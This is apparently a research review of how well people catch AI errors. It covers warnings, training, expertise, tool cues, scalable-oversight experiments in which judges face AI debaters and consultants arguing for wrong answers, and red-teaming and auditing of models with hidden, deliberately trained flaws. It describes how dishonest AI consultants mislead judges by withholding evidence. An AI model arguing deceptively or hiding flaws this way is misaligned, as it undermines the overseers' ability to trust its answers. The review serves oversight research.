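
| Measure | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 51% | 44% |
| Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | 37% | 19% |
| d′ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Right decisions | 57% | 62% |

The difference in catch rates could easily be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them tell wrong answers from right ones. The apparent drop in d′ may also be due to chance, because the sample was small. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had skimmed the full text in under 30 seconds, which probably made the text look slightly more effective than it was.

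When the students rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they usually did not find the right one. In 69 such cases, they chose correctly from the four remaining options 22 times (32%), little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The text had told them about ChatGPT, but they needed a way to solve or check the puzzle.

Other short texts have worked better, including two that Puppart and Aru cite. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a brief warning that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a language model differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. Chiang and Yin's warning also told people where to expect mistakes, which is more useful than knowing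 that mistakes happen.

A longer course with practice had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. After an explanation of how language models work and fail, these pupils practised in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result, and then revised the prompt or asked another question.

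Two days later, all 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but three of the six prompts left out important information and were likely to produce an incomplete answer. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also matched the quality of the prompts more closely. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

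The workshop seems to have done more to make pupils act on their doubts than to make those doubts more accurate. The trained pupils' d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking a follow-up question is still valuable, and among the trained pupils it was associated with better final answers. This kind of practice might help a reviewer who suspects a mistake but approves the draft anyway.

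But the researchers assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The two groups may therefore have differed in ability or motivation. The study measured how pupils handled poor prompts and incomplete answers, and a false claim in a complete, fluent answer could be much harder to notice.

Organisations should judge a course by such tests rather than by surveys of how well informed reviewers feel afterwards. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the role of a language model in training reported higher AI literacy than a control group (55.2 points against 51.4), but the experiment was about resisting persuasion, not catching errors. Clerc and colleagues found no correlation between pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their scores on the science problems.

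### Warnings when people can check the answer

A one-sentence warning can sometimes help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI system labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all of them samples in which one particular colour made up 60% of the cells. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

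The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of describing the AI's accuracy. The second, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never received AI advice. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

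| Experiment | What people read about AI errors | Mistakes while the AI was on | Mistakes after it was turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
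| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warnings clearly helped in the second experiment. In the first, only the group that read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the AI phase. That group did not differ significantly from the group that read "80% correct", so the experiment offers at best weak evidence for stating the error rate instead of the accuracy.

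In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people afterwards, because the warned group no longer did significantly worse than the group without AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for lasting protection is weaker than this conclusion implies. The three experiments suggest that warnings help somewhat but not reliably.

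Knowing the AI's error rate was not enough to keep students from following its mistakes. In the first experiment, the uninformed students made the most mistakes on the samples the AI got wrong, yet their later estimate of its error rate, 22%, was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate.

Unlike the text in the Estonian study, the warnings did not noticeably increase mistakes when the AI was right, probably because participants could check the answer by looking at the cells again. Students in the Estonian study who doubted the AI still had to solve a puzzle. At the housing charity, "check every deadline against the statute" should therefore work better than "AI can make mistakes", if the trainee can open the statute and understand it.

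General calls for scepticism can fail even on simple visual tasks. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, gave people AI advice that got worse for part of the experiment. Participants classified geometric shapes in one task and judged whether images were real or AI-generated in the other. The researchers told some of them to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice. According to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, this instruction hardly changed how people used the advice and tended to make them perform worse. People noticed the extra mistakes without the instruction and lowered their trust, which didn't fully recover when the advice improved.

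### Whether expertise protects reviewers

Professionals who know a subject well can compare the AI's answer with their own, so expertise might help them catch AI errors where a warning cannot. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested this with 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

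| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well, so a supervisor who tested them only on correct suggestions could not have known who would resist a wrong one. The researchers made up the suggestions, and the 30% error rate was high, so we can't infer from these percentages how often radiologists follow wrong advice from real products.

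Other comparisons between more and less experienced people mostly agree. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors answered wrongly on 66% of the questions where the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. When the AI gave only written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small breast-imaging simulation, found that more advanced trainees were much less susceptible to automation bias. Expertise reduces the problem in these studies, but hiring experts does not remove the need for training.

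In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked whether professionals treat a machine's mistake differently from a colleague's. The news site Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 Greek teachers took part and describes the task. Each teacher saw a pupil's work with a suggested mark of 5. This was either too harsh, for a pupil who had four of five answers right and deserved 8, or too lenient, for a pupil who had one right and deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI system, and the teacher then gave their own mark.

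When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI gave marks 22% further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more able and responsible. That explanation is plausible, but it relies on a statistical analysis of the teachers' opinions, which the researchers did not vary independently.

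The teachers most likely to defer to a harsh AI mark were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or felt confident with technology, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Choosing reviewers for their confidence with technology is therefore risky. All the participants were teachers, so the experiment can't show whether teachers resist wrong marks better than other people.

The difference between harsh and lenient mistakes could matter outside schools. Reviewers may be less suspicious of a draft that wrongly tells a tenant they have no defence against eviction than of one that wrongly promises a defence, because the harsher answer may sound careful and authoritative. Nobody has tested this with legal advice, but a trainer could easily plant both kinds of error and compare how often reviewers catch each.

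Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. The team is developing a course for teachers based on this principle. Their experiment did not test a warning, but the recommendation fits the evidence that people learn more from encountering an AI system's failures than from hearing about them.

### Changing the tool as well as the reviewer

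Unlike a course, which has to prepare people for mistakes they may meet weeks later, a tool can warn them about the case they are working on. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool with 72 physicians who had AI training. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

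One randomly chosen group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two cues. The first gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second gave each recommendation a rating and a coloured light, based on the average from three language models of different families. Syfrah's *NCT07328815* (2026), a copy of the trial's registration, explains the colours:

- Red meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so the case needed close examination.
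- Orange meant that it was at or above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that the models fully agreed, though the physician still saw a standard caution.

The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher on average (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so this gain was in addition to any benefit from their courses. It does not show that redesigning the tool works better than training, because the trial included no untrained physicians, with or without the cues. We also can't subtract the 7.6 points from the 14.0 points in the first trial to find how much harm remained, because the first trial used an older model and compared flawed advice with unaltered advice.

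The researchers tested the two cues together, so either could have produced the gain. I suspect that most of it came from the coloured light, because the light marks which recommendations to doubt, while a general accuracy figure indicates only roughly how many. It's also unclear from an overall score whether physicians got better at detecting errors or at using sound advice.

The light may work less well on errors that a model makes on its own. The researchers planted the mistakes in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three other models had no reason to make the same ones. In real work, several models might make the same mistake and so give it a green light. A panel of models could therefore miss the subtle errors that most need a human reviewer.

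Adding information to the screen does not always help. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who rated how concerned they were about ten patients. They worked without AI help, with an AI prediction of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100% on the researchers' measure, even when the notes didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which seems to have outweighed the other information.

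The university concludes that good AI and brief training are not enough to make such systems safe. But it describes no untrained group, so its study is better evidence about the display than about the training. The study suggests that a warning should be at least as prominent as the recommendation it applies to.

The housing charity could combine a short course with a similar tool. The course would teach trainees where the model tends to fail and have them practise the checks, and the tool would use other models to rate each draft. Drafts rated red could go straight to the lawyer while trainees are new. The main risk is that trainees stop checking drafts rated green, and so trust several models instead of one. The trainer should therefore plant errors in some green drafts and measure the catch rate on those drafts separately.

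## Experiments with human judges of capable models

Most people in the studies so far checked simulated aids, older software or advice that researchers had altered. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have run experiments in which people judge answers from language models with more knowledge of the subject than they have. The researchers wanted to compare procedures for judging, not ways of preparing judges, but some of them trained, filtered or coached their judges. Their results therefore give some idea of how much a judge's skill matters and whether practice improves it.

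### How the experiments work

To find out whether people can judge a model that knows more than they do, researchers need someone who knows the right answers. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, places the model between two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the steps:

1. The researchers choose a task that the model does better than most people but worse than experts.
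2. People who are not experts try to get reliable answers out of the model, using whatever method is on trial. They get no help from the experts, not even from anything the experts have written.
3. When these people are satisfied, the experts check the results.
4. The researchers change the method and try again.

An experiment might ask people with no medical training to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good research and a lot of nonsense. The goal is a method that works the first time, so people can rely on it when no expert can check the advice. Researchers usually use questions with known answers instead of having experts check the results.

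One such method is debate, where a judge chooses between two AI debaters. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer the researchers assign. The assigned answer is right half the time, and the judge doesn't know when it is right. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would give anyway.

The score a judge can get by deferring to the model depends on the set-up. A judge who always agrees with an assigned consultant scores 50%, while one who always agrees with an open consultant scores as well as the model does. In a debate between two equally good debaters, the judge has nobody to defer to. A score of 75% is therefore good with an assigned consultant, but if the model is right 75% of the time, a judge could get the same score with an open consultant by always agreeing.

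The researchers also need judges who can't answer the questions themselves. Some choose subjects that few people know. Others hide information from the judge, typically by using QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote.

### Whether people improved on the model's answers

Bowman and colleagues gave people a chatbot to use however they liked. Five people answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Another five answered QuALITY questions with only five minutes to look at each story. The researchers left out the person in each group who had done far better than the others without the model.

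| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people using the model | 78% | 86% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. This looks like successful oversight, and the participants described sensible techniques. Some asked the model for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others asked whether each option was true or false, and restarted the conversation between options to see if the model contradicted itself.

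*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the conversations and suggests a simpler explanation for the exam questions, which is that people answered the ones they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A second set of conversations, with a stronger model, showed the same pattern.

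This strategy would produce roughly the scores that Bowman and colleagues found. The exam questions had four options, so someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 57% right, which is what people scored alone. If they accepted the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would get 76% right. People using the model got 75%. The close match is partly luck, because people and the model probably struggled with some of the same questions. But the participants could have done this well without catching a single error on a question they couldn't answer themselves.

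The strategy adds less as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same person would improve on it by only about 2 points, all on questions the person could have answered alone.

The message counts are weaker evidence than the calculation, because people may have asked more about questions that were hard for everyone. The strategy also can't explain the results on the story questions, where nobody knew the answers beforehand and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it. This is real checking, and a reviewer needs the same habit when comparing a draft with its source.

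Practice did not obviously help. Participants saw the right answer after every question, yet their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their 100 questions. With about 400 answers in each half, the true change could be between a loss of roughly 5 points and a gain of 7. The questions also covered so many subjects that people learned little from one answer that would help with the next. And although participants could see that they were wrong, they weren't shown which check would have exposed the mistake.

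In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer from their own knowledge, and found that people helped by a model no longer did better than the model alone. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who simply chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. Those who first read its arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

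### Why research raised confidence in wrong answers

Because four questions and a chatbot give people little to work with, Recchia and colleagues gave participants far more time in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, all of whom had already completed a miniature version of the task. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language.

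For each question, participants first gave a probability for each possible answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without generative AI, they gave their final probabilities. A randomly chosen half also received six questions from GPT-4, meant to guide their research and help them check its answer.

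GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People with the guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first wave of 67 people, the guidance group did significantly worse (72% against 74%), but in the second wave of 39 it did not.

At 20 minutes per question, the participants spent a total of about 1,700 hours on research, and they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Accepting everything would have given each person 36 correct judgments out of 48, and people without the guidance averaged about 35.5. They rejected roughly one right answer for every wrong answer they caught.

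Researching a question tended to increase people's confidence in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was at least somewhat informative. But many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as evidence that the answer was right. One participant, unable to settle a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

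Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. In some cases it may also have been a reasonable response to ignorance. If you know that a model is usually right and you find no evidence either way, accepting its answer is the best you can do. The mistake is to become more confident after a search that would probably have missed an error. A trainer could address this by asking trainees, before they search, what they would expect to find if the answer were wrong and whether they would recognise it.

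Better guidance might have helped. Experts looked at the six research questions for each of the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Many would also have taken a long time to research properly. People with the guidance moved towards wrong answers as much as people without it, but less towards right ones. The text about ChatGPT in the Estonian study of school students had a similar effect.

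The researchers randomised the guidance rather than any training, so the experiment can't show whether a course would have helped. The judges worked alone in subjects that most of them didn't know, and the results show that time, internet access and a general warning are not enough. Medical, legal or constructed-language experience made no significant difference either, although the questionnaire used for this comparison is a crude measure of expertise.

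### How researchers chose and prepared debate judges

The two best-known debate experiments used judges with much more preparation. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and the last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

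These judges got a lot of feedback. They learned the right answer after every debate, explained in writing why they had been right or wrong, and could see their rank on a leaderboard. The group also met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. These meetings produced the advice that a judge questioning a consultant should ask for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not yet quoted, and should present the consultant with the best case for the other answer.

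When people argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a significant difference. When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 repeated itself, quoted little useful evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges caught 87% of GPT-4's dishonest consultancies and 60% of people's.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used newer models and a more formal programme. They recruited 30 people through a company that supplies workers for labelling data, looking for fluent English and good general reasoning. Preparation then took three stages:

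1. For a week, the recruits practised on 24 questions, divided equally between debate and consultancy, with and without the chance to ask questions. They learned the right answer each time.
2. The researchers kept 21 of the 30, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions.
3. The 21 judged seven more batches of questions over five weeks, with no further feedback, while the researchers adjusted the models and instructions.

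Each judge then answered 47 questions in the main test. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. In consultancies, judges again had difficulty when the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues wanted a way to choose judges that would still work when nobody knows the answers, so they did not select them by how many questions they got right. Selecting by agreement is one possible solution to Irving and Askell's problem of picking out good judges, but it is risky because if most recruits share a mistaken belief, the filter removes those who don't. The researchers did not report how the nine rejected recruits would have done in the main test, so we can't tell how much the filter helped.

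The results of both experiments also depend on judges having some facts they could trust, because a program confirmed that each quotation came from the story. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was that they could read the text, whereas a reviewer of a legal or scientific answer may have the whole source and still not understand what it implies.

### Which mistakes better judging could prevent

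Researchers in both debate projects read through the wrong decisions and recorded what had caused each one. Some had more than one cause.

| Cause of a wrong decision | Michael and colleagues, debates | Khan and colleagues, debates | Michael and colleagues, consultancies | Khan and colleagues, consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed or misread an important point | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
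| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Honest side used its evidence badly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | – | 52% | 74% |

The percentages for Michael and colleagues come from only about two dozen wrong decisions of each kind. Still, training judges to read more attentively might have prevented a fair number of the mistakes in debates. It could have done little about the larger number in which the judge never saw the evidence because the honest debater failed to present it.

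Most wrong decisions in consultancies came from evidence that the consultant withheld. More scepticism wouldn't necessarily have helped. Khan and colleagues blamed excessive trust for only 14% of the wrong decisions, and they point out that a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or it doesn't exist. People in Recchia and colleagues' experiment had the same problem when their searches found nothing.

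Better questioning might draw out more evidence, and Michael and colleagues describe a judge who did this. But Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a finished debate. This is surprising, given that Irving and Askell's informal trial went wrong because the debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking. Perhaps the debaters answered badly, or the judges asked the wrong questions.

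Some mistakes are better addressed by a rule than by training. In a third of the wrong decisions in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the other debater had no chance to reply. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. The housing charity could similarly require reviewers to open one more source whenever a draft changes their mind.

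### Strong opinions and misplaced confidence

The judges in the debate experiments answered questions about science-fiction stories, in which they had no personal stake. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people on claims about COVID-19, on which many had strong opinions. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges rated claims as true or false before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one consultant.

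| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Consultancy made judges with mainstream views less accurate, perhaps because a wrong consultant could talk them out of a correct belief with nobody there to reply. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a wrong consultant contradicted them.

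We can calculate how well these judges detected errors in the consultancy experiment by counting a final answer against the consultant as a flag. They flagged 37% of the wrong consultants and 16% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.7. They had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, but they were reluctant to reject the consultant's answer.

Judges' confidence was also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, with final Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that baseline after debate and worse after consultancy. Judges in both conditions were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

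Practised judges have this problem too. Michael and colleagues scored each judge with a formula that rewards honest probabilities and charges a small penalty for each extra round:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gave the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start scores −1. In consultancies with people, judges picked the right answer 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, and the penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 of that. If they had always reported 74% confidence in their choice, they would have averaged about −0.83 before the penalty. Their occasional confident mistakes lost them more points than all their correct decisions gained.

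The judges were experienced debaters who saw a score after every case. In debates between people, they were still right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026), neither judging experience nor knowing a bias by name protected the judges, and the most confident judges were right less than half of the time. Teaching reviewers a list of biases may therefore help them little, and a supervisor should not treat a reviewer's confidence as proof of skill.

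But a judge's confidence can be useful for deciding what to check again. Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates. They were at least 75% sure in 65% of the debates, and they were right in 94% of those. For every 100 debates, referring the other 35 to a second person would have reduced the number of uncaught mistakes from about 12 to about 4, assuming that person was always right.

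### What comparisons by experience can show

None of the five experiments by Bowman, Michael, Khan, Rahman, Recchia and their colleagues randomly assigned judges to training or no training.

| Study | How the researchers selected or prepared judges | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Left out the best person in each group and showed the right answer after every question | People with and without a model |
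| Michael and colleagues | Recruited mostly experienced debaters and gave them regular feedback | Debate and consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Trained 30 people for a week and kept 21 | Debate and consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | Chose people by their views on COVID-19 | Debate and consultancy |
| Recchia and colleagues | Hired people who had completed a miniature version of the task | Research with and without AI guidance |

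Khan and colleagues' trained judges were right in 88% of debates, while Rahman and colleagues' judges, who were chosen for their opinions, were right in 70%. We cannot use this gap to judge the effect of a week of training, because the tasks, the models and the quality of the evidence all differed, and people with strong views may be harder to persuade.

Comparing experienced and inexperienced judges within one study is better, but experienced judges can look better even if nobody has learned anything, because good judges may enjoy the work and stay longer, or researchers may keep them and drop the others. Following the same people over time avoids that problem, but the work changes too. Khan and colleagues' judges were right in 86% to 92% of static debates, depending on the batch, but each batch had new questions and most had different models or instructions. In Michael and colleagues' project,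 consultancies only began in June 2023, four months after the debates. By then the judges had far more practice, so their lower accuracy in consultancies can't have come from a lack of general experience, though they were new to that task.

Such comparisons are more informative when experience makes no difference, because if experienced judges still make a mistake, judging many cases is not enough to prevent it. A course designed around the mistake might still help. In the spacecraft experiments, practice helped only with the kind of failure that trainees had met, so years of judging might teach people nothing about an error that no one had explained to them.

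A proper test of training would be feasible. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy between people was only 4 to 6 points. A trial of the same size that randomised who took a training course, rather than who received AI guidance, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. It would need the same 1,700 hours of research, plus training time. Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training and continuous feedback for future judges, and Bowman and colleagues expect that calibration training would have improved their results, but neither group tested this.

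### Training, selection, groups and AI help

An organisation with a limited budget could train its reviewers, look for better ones, have several people check each output, or give reviewers an AI assistant. The experiments provide some evidence on each of these options except training.

Choosing people with relevant knowledge can achieve more than giving everyone else an assistant. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group. In the exam group, that person scored 84% without the model, while the others scored 75% with it. In the story group, the excluded person scored 89% alone, and the others scored 77% with help. The researchers couldn't rule out cheating, but thought the two were simply very good at trivia and speed-reading. This advantage won't last, because a newer model may know more than the trivia expert.

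Judging skill, as opposed to knowledge, also seems to vary. Michael and colleagues' top two judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. Some of that is luck, since the researchers picked them out afterwards. Their statistical model, which allows for luck, implies that a judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 90% of debates between people, and a judge one standard deviation below in about 79%. For consultancies with GPT-4, the range is much wider, from about 52% to 97%, but it is very uncertain because there were only 76 of them. If it is even roughly right, the choice of judge matters most when a judge faces a model alone, as most reviewers do.

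By contrast, selecting the best judges would probably have achieved little in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. On 48 questions, luck alone can produce a spread of about 6 points between people of equal ability, so there may have been few outstanding judges. People score similarly when none of them knows the subject and they all rely on the same answer.

The best direct evidence is for pooling several people's judgments. Khan and colleagues combined up to six judges' decisions on each question, giving more weight to confident decisions, and accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues (2026) with 507 people, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and weighted voting by groups reached 65.3%.

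Voting works well only if people make different mistakes. Khan and colleagues generated a new debate for each judge, so a bad argument that misled one judge might never have reached the others. But reviewers who read the same AI draft all see the same persuasive error. The results from Bowman and colleagues fit this explanation. On the exam questions, a weighted vote raised accuracy by 9 points when people worked alone but by only 3 when they all used the same model. On the story questions, it raised accuracy by 1 point when people worked alone and by 9 when they used the model, perhaps because people working alone were mostly guessing, while those using the model each found different passages.

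Voting can't correct an error that most reviewers accept. All twelve experts in the EduPanel study accepted the same mistake about DNA replication, and a vote would only have made the mistake look more certain. The charity would benefit most from a second reviewer who starts from the statute instead of the draft and gives a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

AI help had mixed results, depending on the kind of help. Research questions from the same model that wrote the answer did not help. Giving judges arguments for both sides seems more promising. In the longer version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that arguments for both answers made judges in the preliminary experiment more accurate when the model was wrong, although the judges were no more accurate overall than the model. Khan and colleagues' and Rahman and colleagues' judges also did better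 with debate than with ordinary consultancy. But reviewers usually face something closer to open consultancy, and Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges of a leading model had done better with any such method than with open consultancy.

For now, the case for training rests on other fields, where short courses modestly improved forecasting and scientific refereeing. Pooling the votes of six debate judges had a larger effect, removing more than half of their mistakes, but it takes six people's time on every case, while a course takes time only once. The two may also work better together. When untrained reviewers all defer to the model, combining their votes adds almost nothing, so teaching each of them to check a different source could make pooling more effective.

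## How red-teamers and model auditors learn

Judges in debate and consultancy experiments have a specific answer to accept or reject, but red-teamers and auditors have to find the problem themselves. At the housing charity, a reviewer reads one draft reply and decides whether to send it. A red-teamer might spend days posing as many different kinds of tenant to look for situations in which the drafting model gives harmful advice. Nobody can tell the red-teamer in advance what those situations are, or whether there are any.

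An auditor checks whether a model has a hidden flaw, a tendency that ordinary use doesn't reveal. For example, the charity's model might favour landlords, but only in certain kinds of dispute. Besides talking to the model, auditors may study its test results, training data and internal workings.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming from military war games to cybersecurity and then to AI. It argues that red-teamers should challenge a project's assumptions as well as test the software. If so, they need to practice judgment as well as tool use, and judgment is harder to teach and test.

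### Why success is hard to score

A trainer with an answer key can confirm that a reviewer was right to approve a draft. But when a red-teamer finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may have been weak, and the report looks much the same either way.

Suppose half of all models have a particular flaw, and an auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds the flaw in 80% of the models that have it, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a model has the flaw from 50% to 17%. If the auditor finds it in only 20% of those models, the chance falls only to 44%. Anyone who relies on the auditor therefore needs to know the auditor's catch rate, and measuring it requires models with known flaws. Researchers create these for auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and others look for it.

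Even when a red-teamer finds something, it may be unclear whether it counts as a flaw. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They explain that testers can usually reproduce a traditional security flaw and judge how serious it is. A harmful answer, however, may appear only some of the time, for reasons nobody understands, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups made 82 attempts to draw harmful behaviour from a language model. The researchers rated 52 attempts as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous.

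*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that many took their definition of success from earlier datasets or software without stating it. It also compares eight evaluators on identical outputs. The choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked safer. A trainer who switched evaluators during a course could therefore see progress that hadn't happened. If trainees are scored by number of successes, one who finds a single weakness and repeats it ten times would also score higher than one who finds three different weaknesses.

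### Whom organisations recruit and how they brief them

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by who took part, from expert red-teamers and specialists in other fields to paid online workers and the general public. The right mix depends on what the model can do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity when it tested GPT-4, while experience with misinformation and bias was more relevant for DALL-E 3, which generates images.

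Microsoft's red team started in 2018 with a focus on security. It now calls in subject experts when neither its own staff nor a language model can judge an answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that models are good enough at recognising hate speech but less reliable at judging answers in fields such as medicine. They also want people who know other languages and cultures, and who can imagine how an answer might affect someone in distress.

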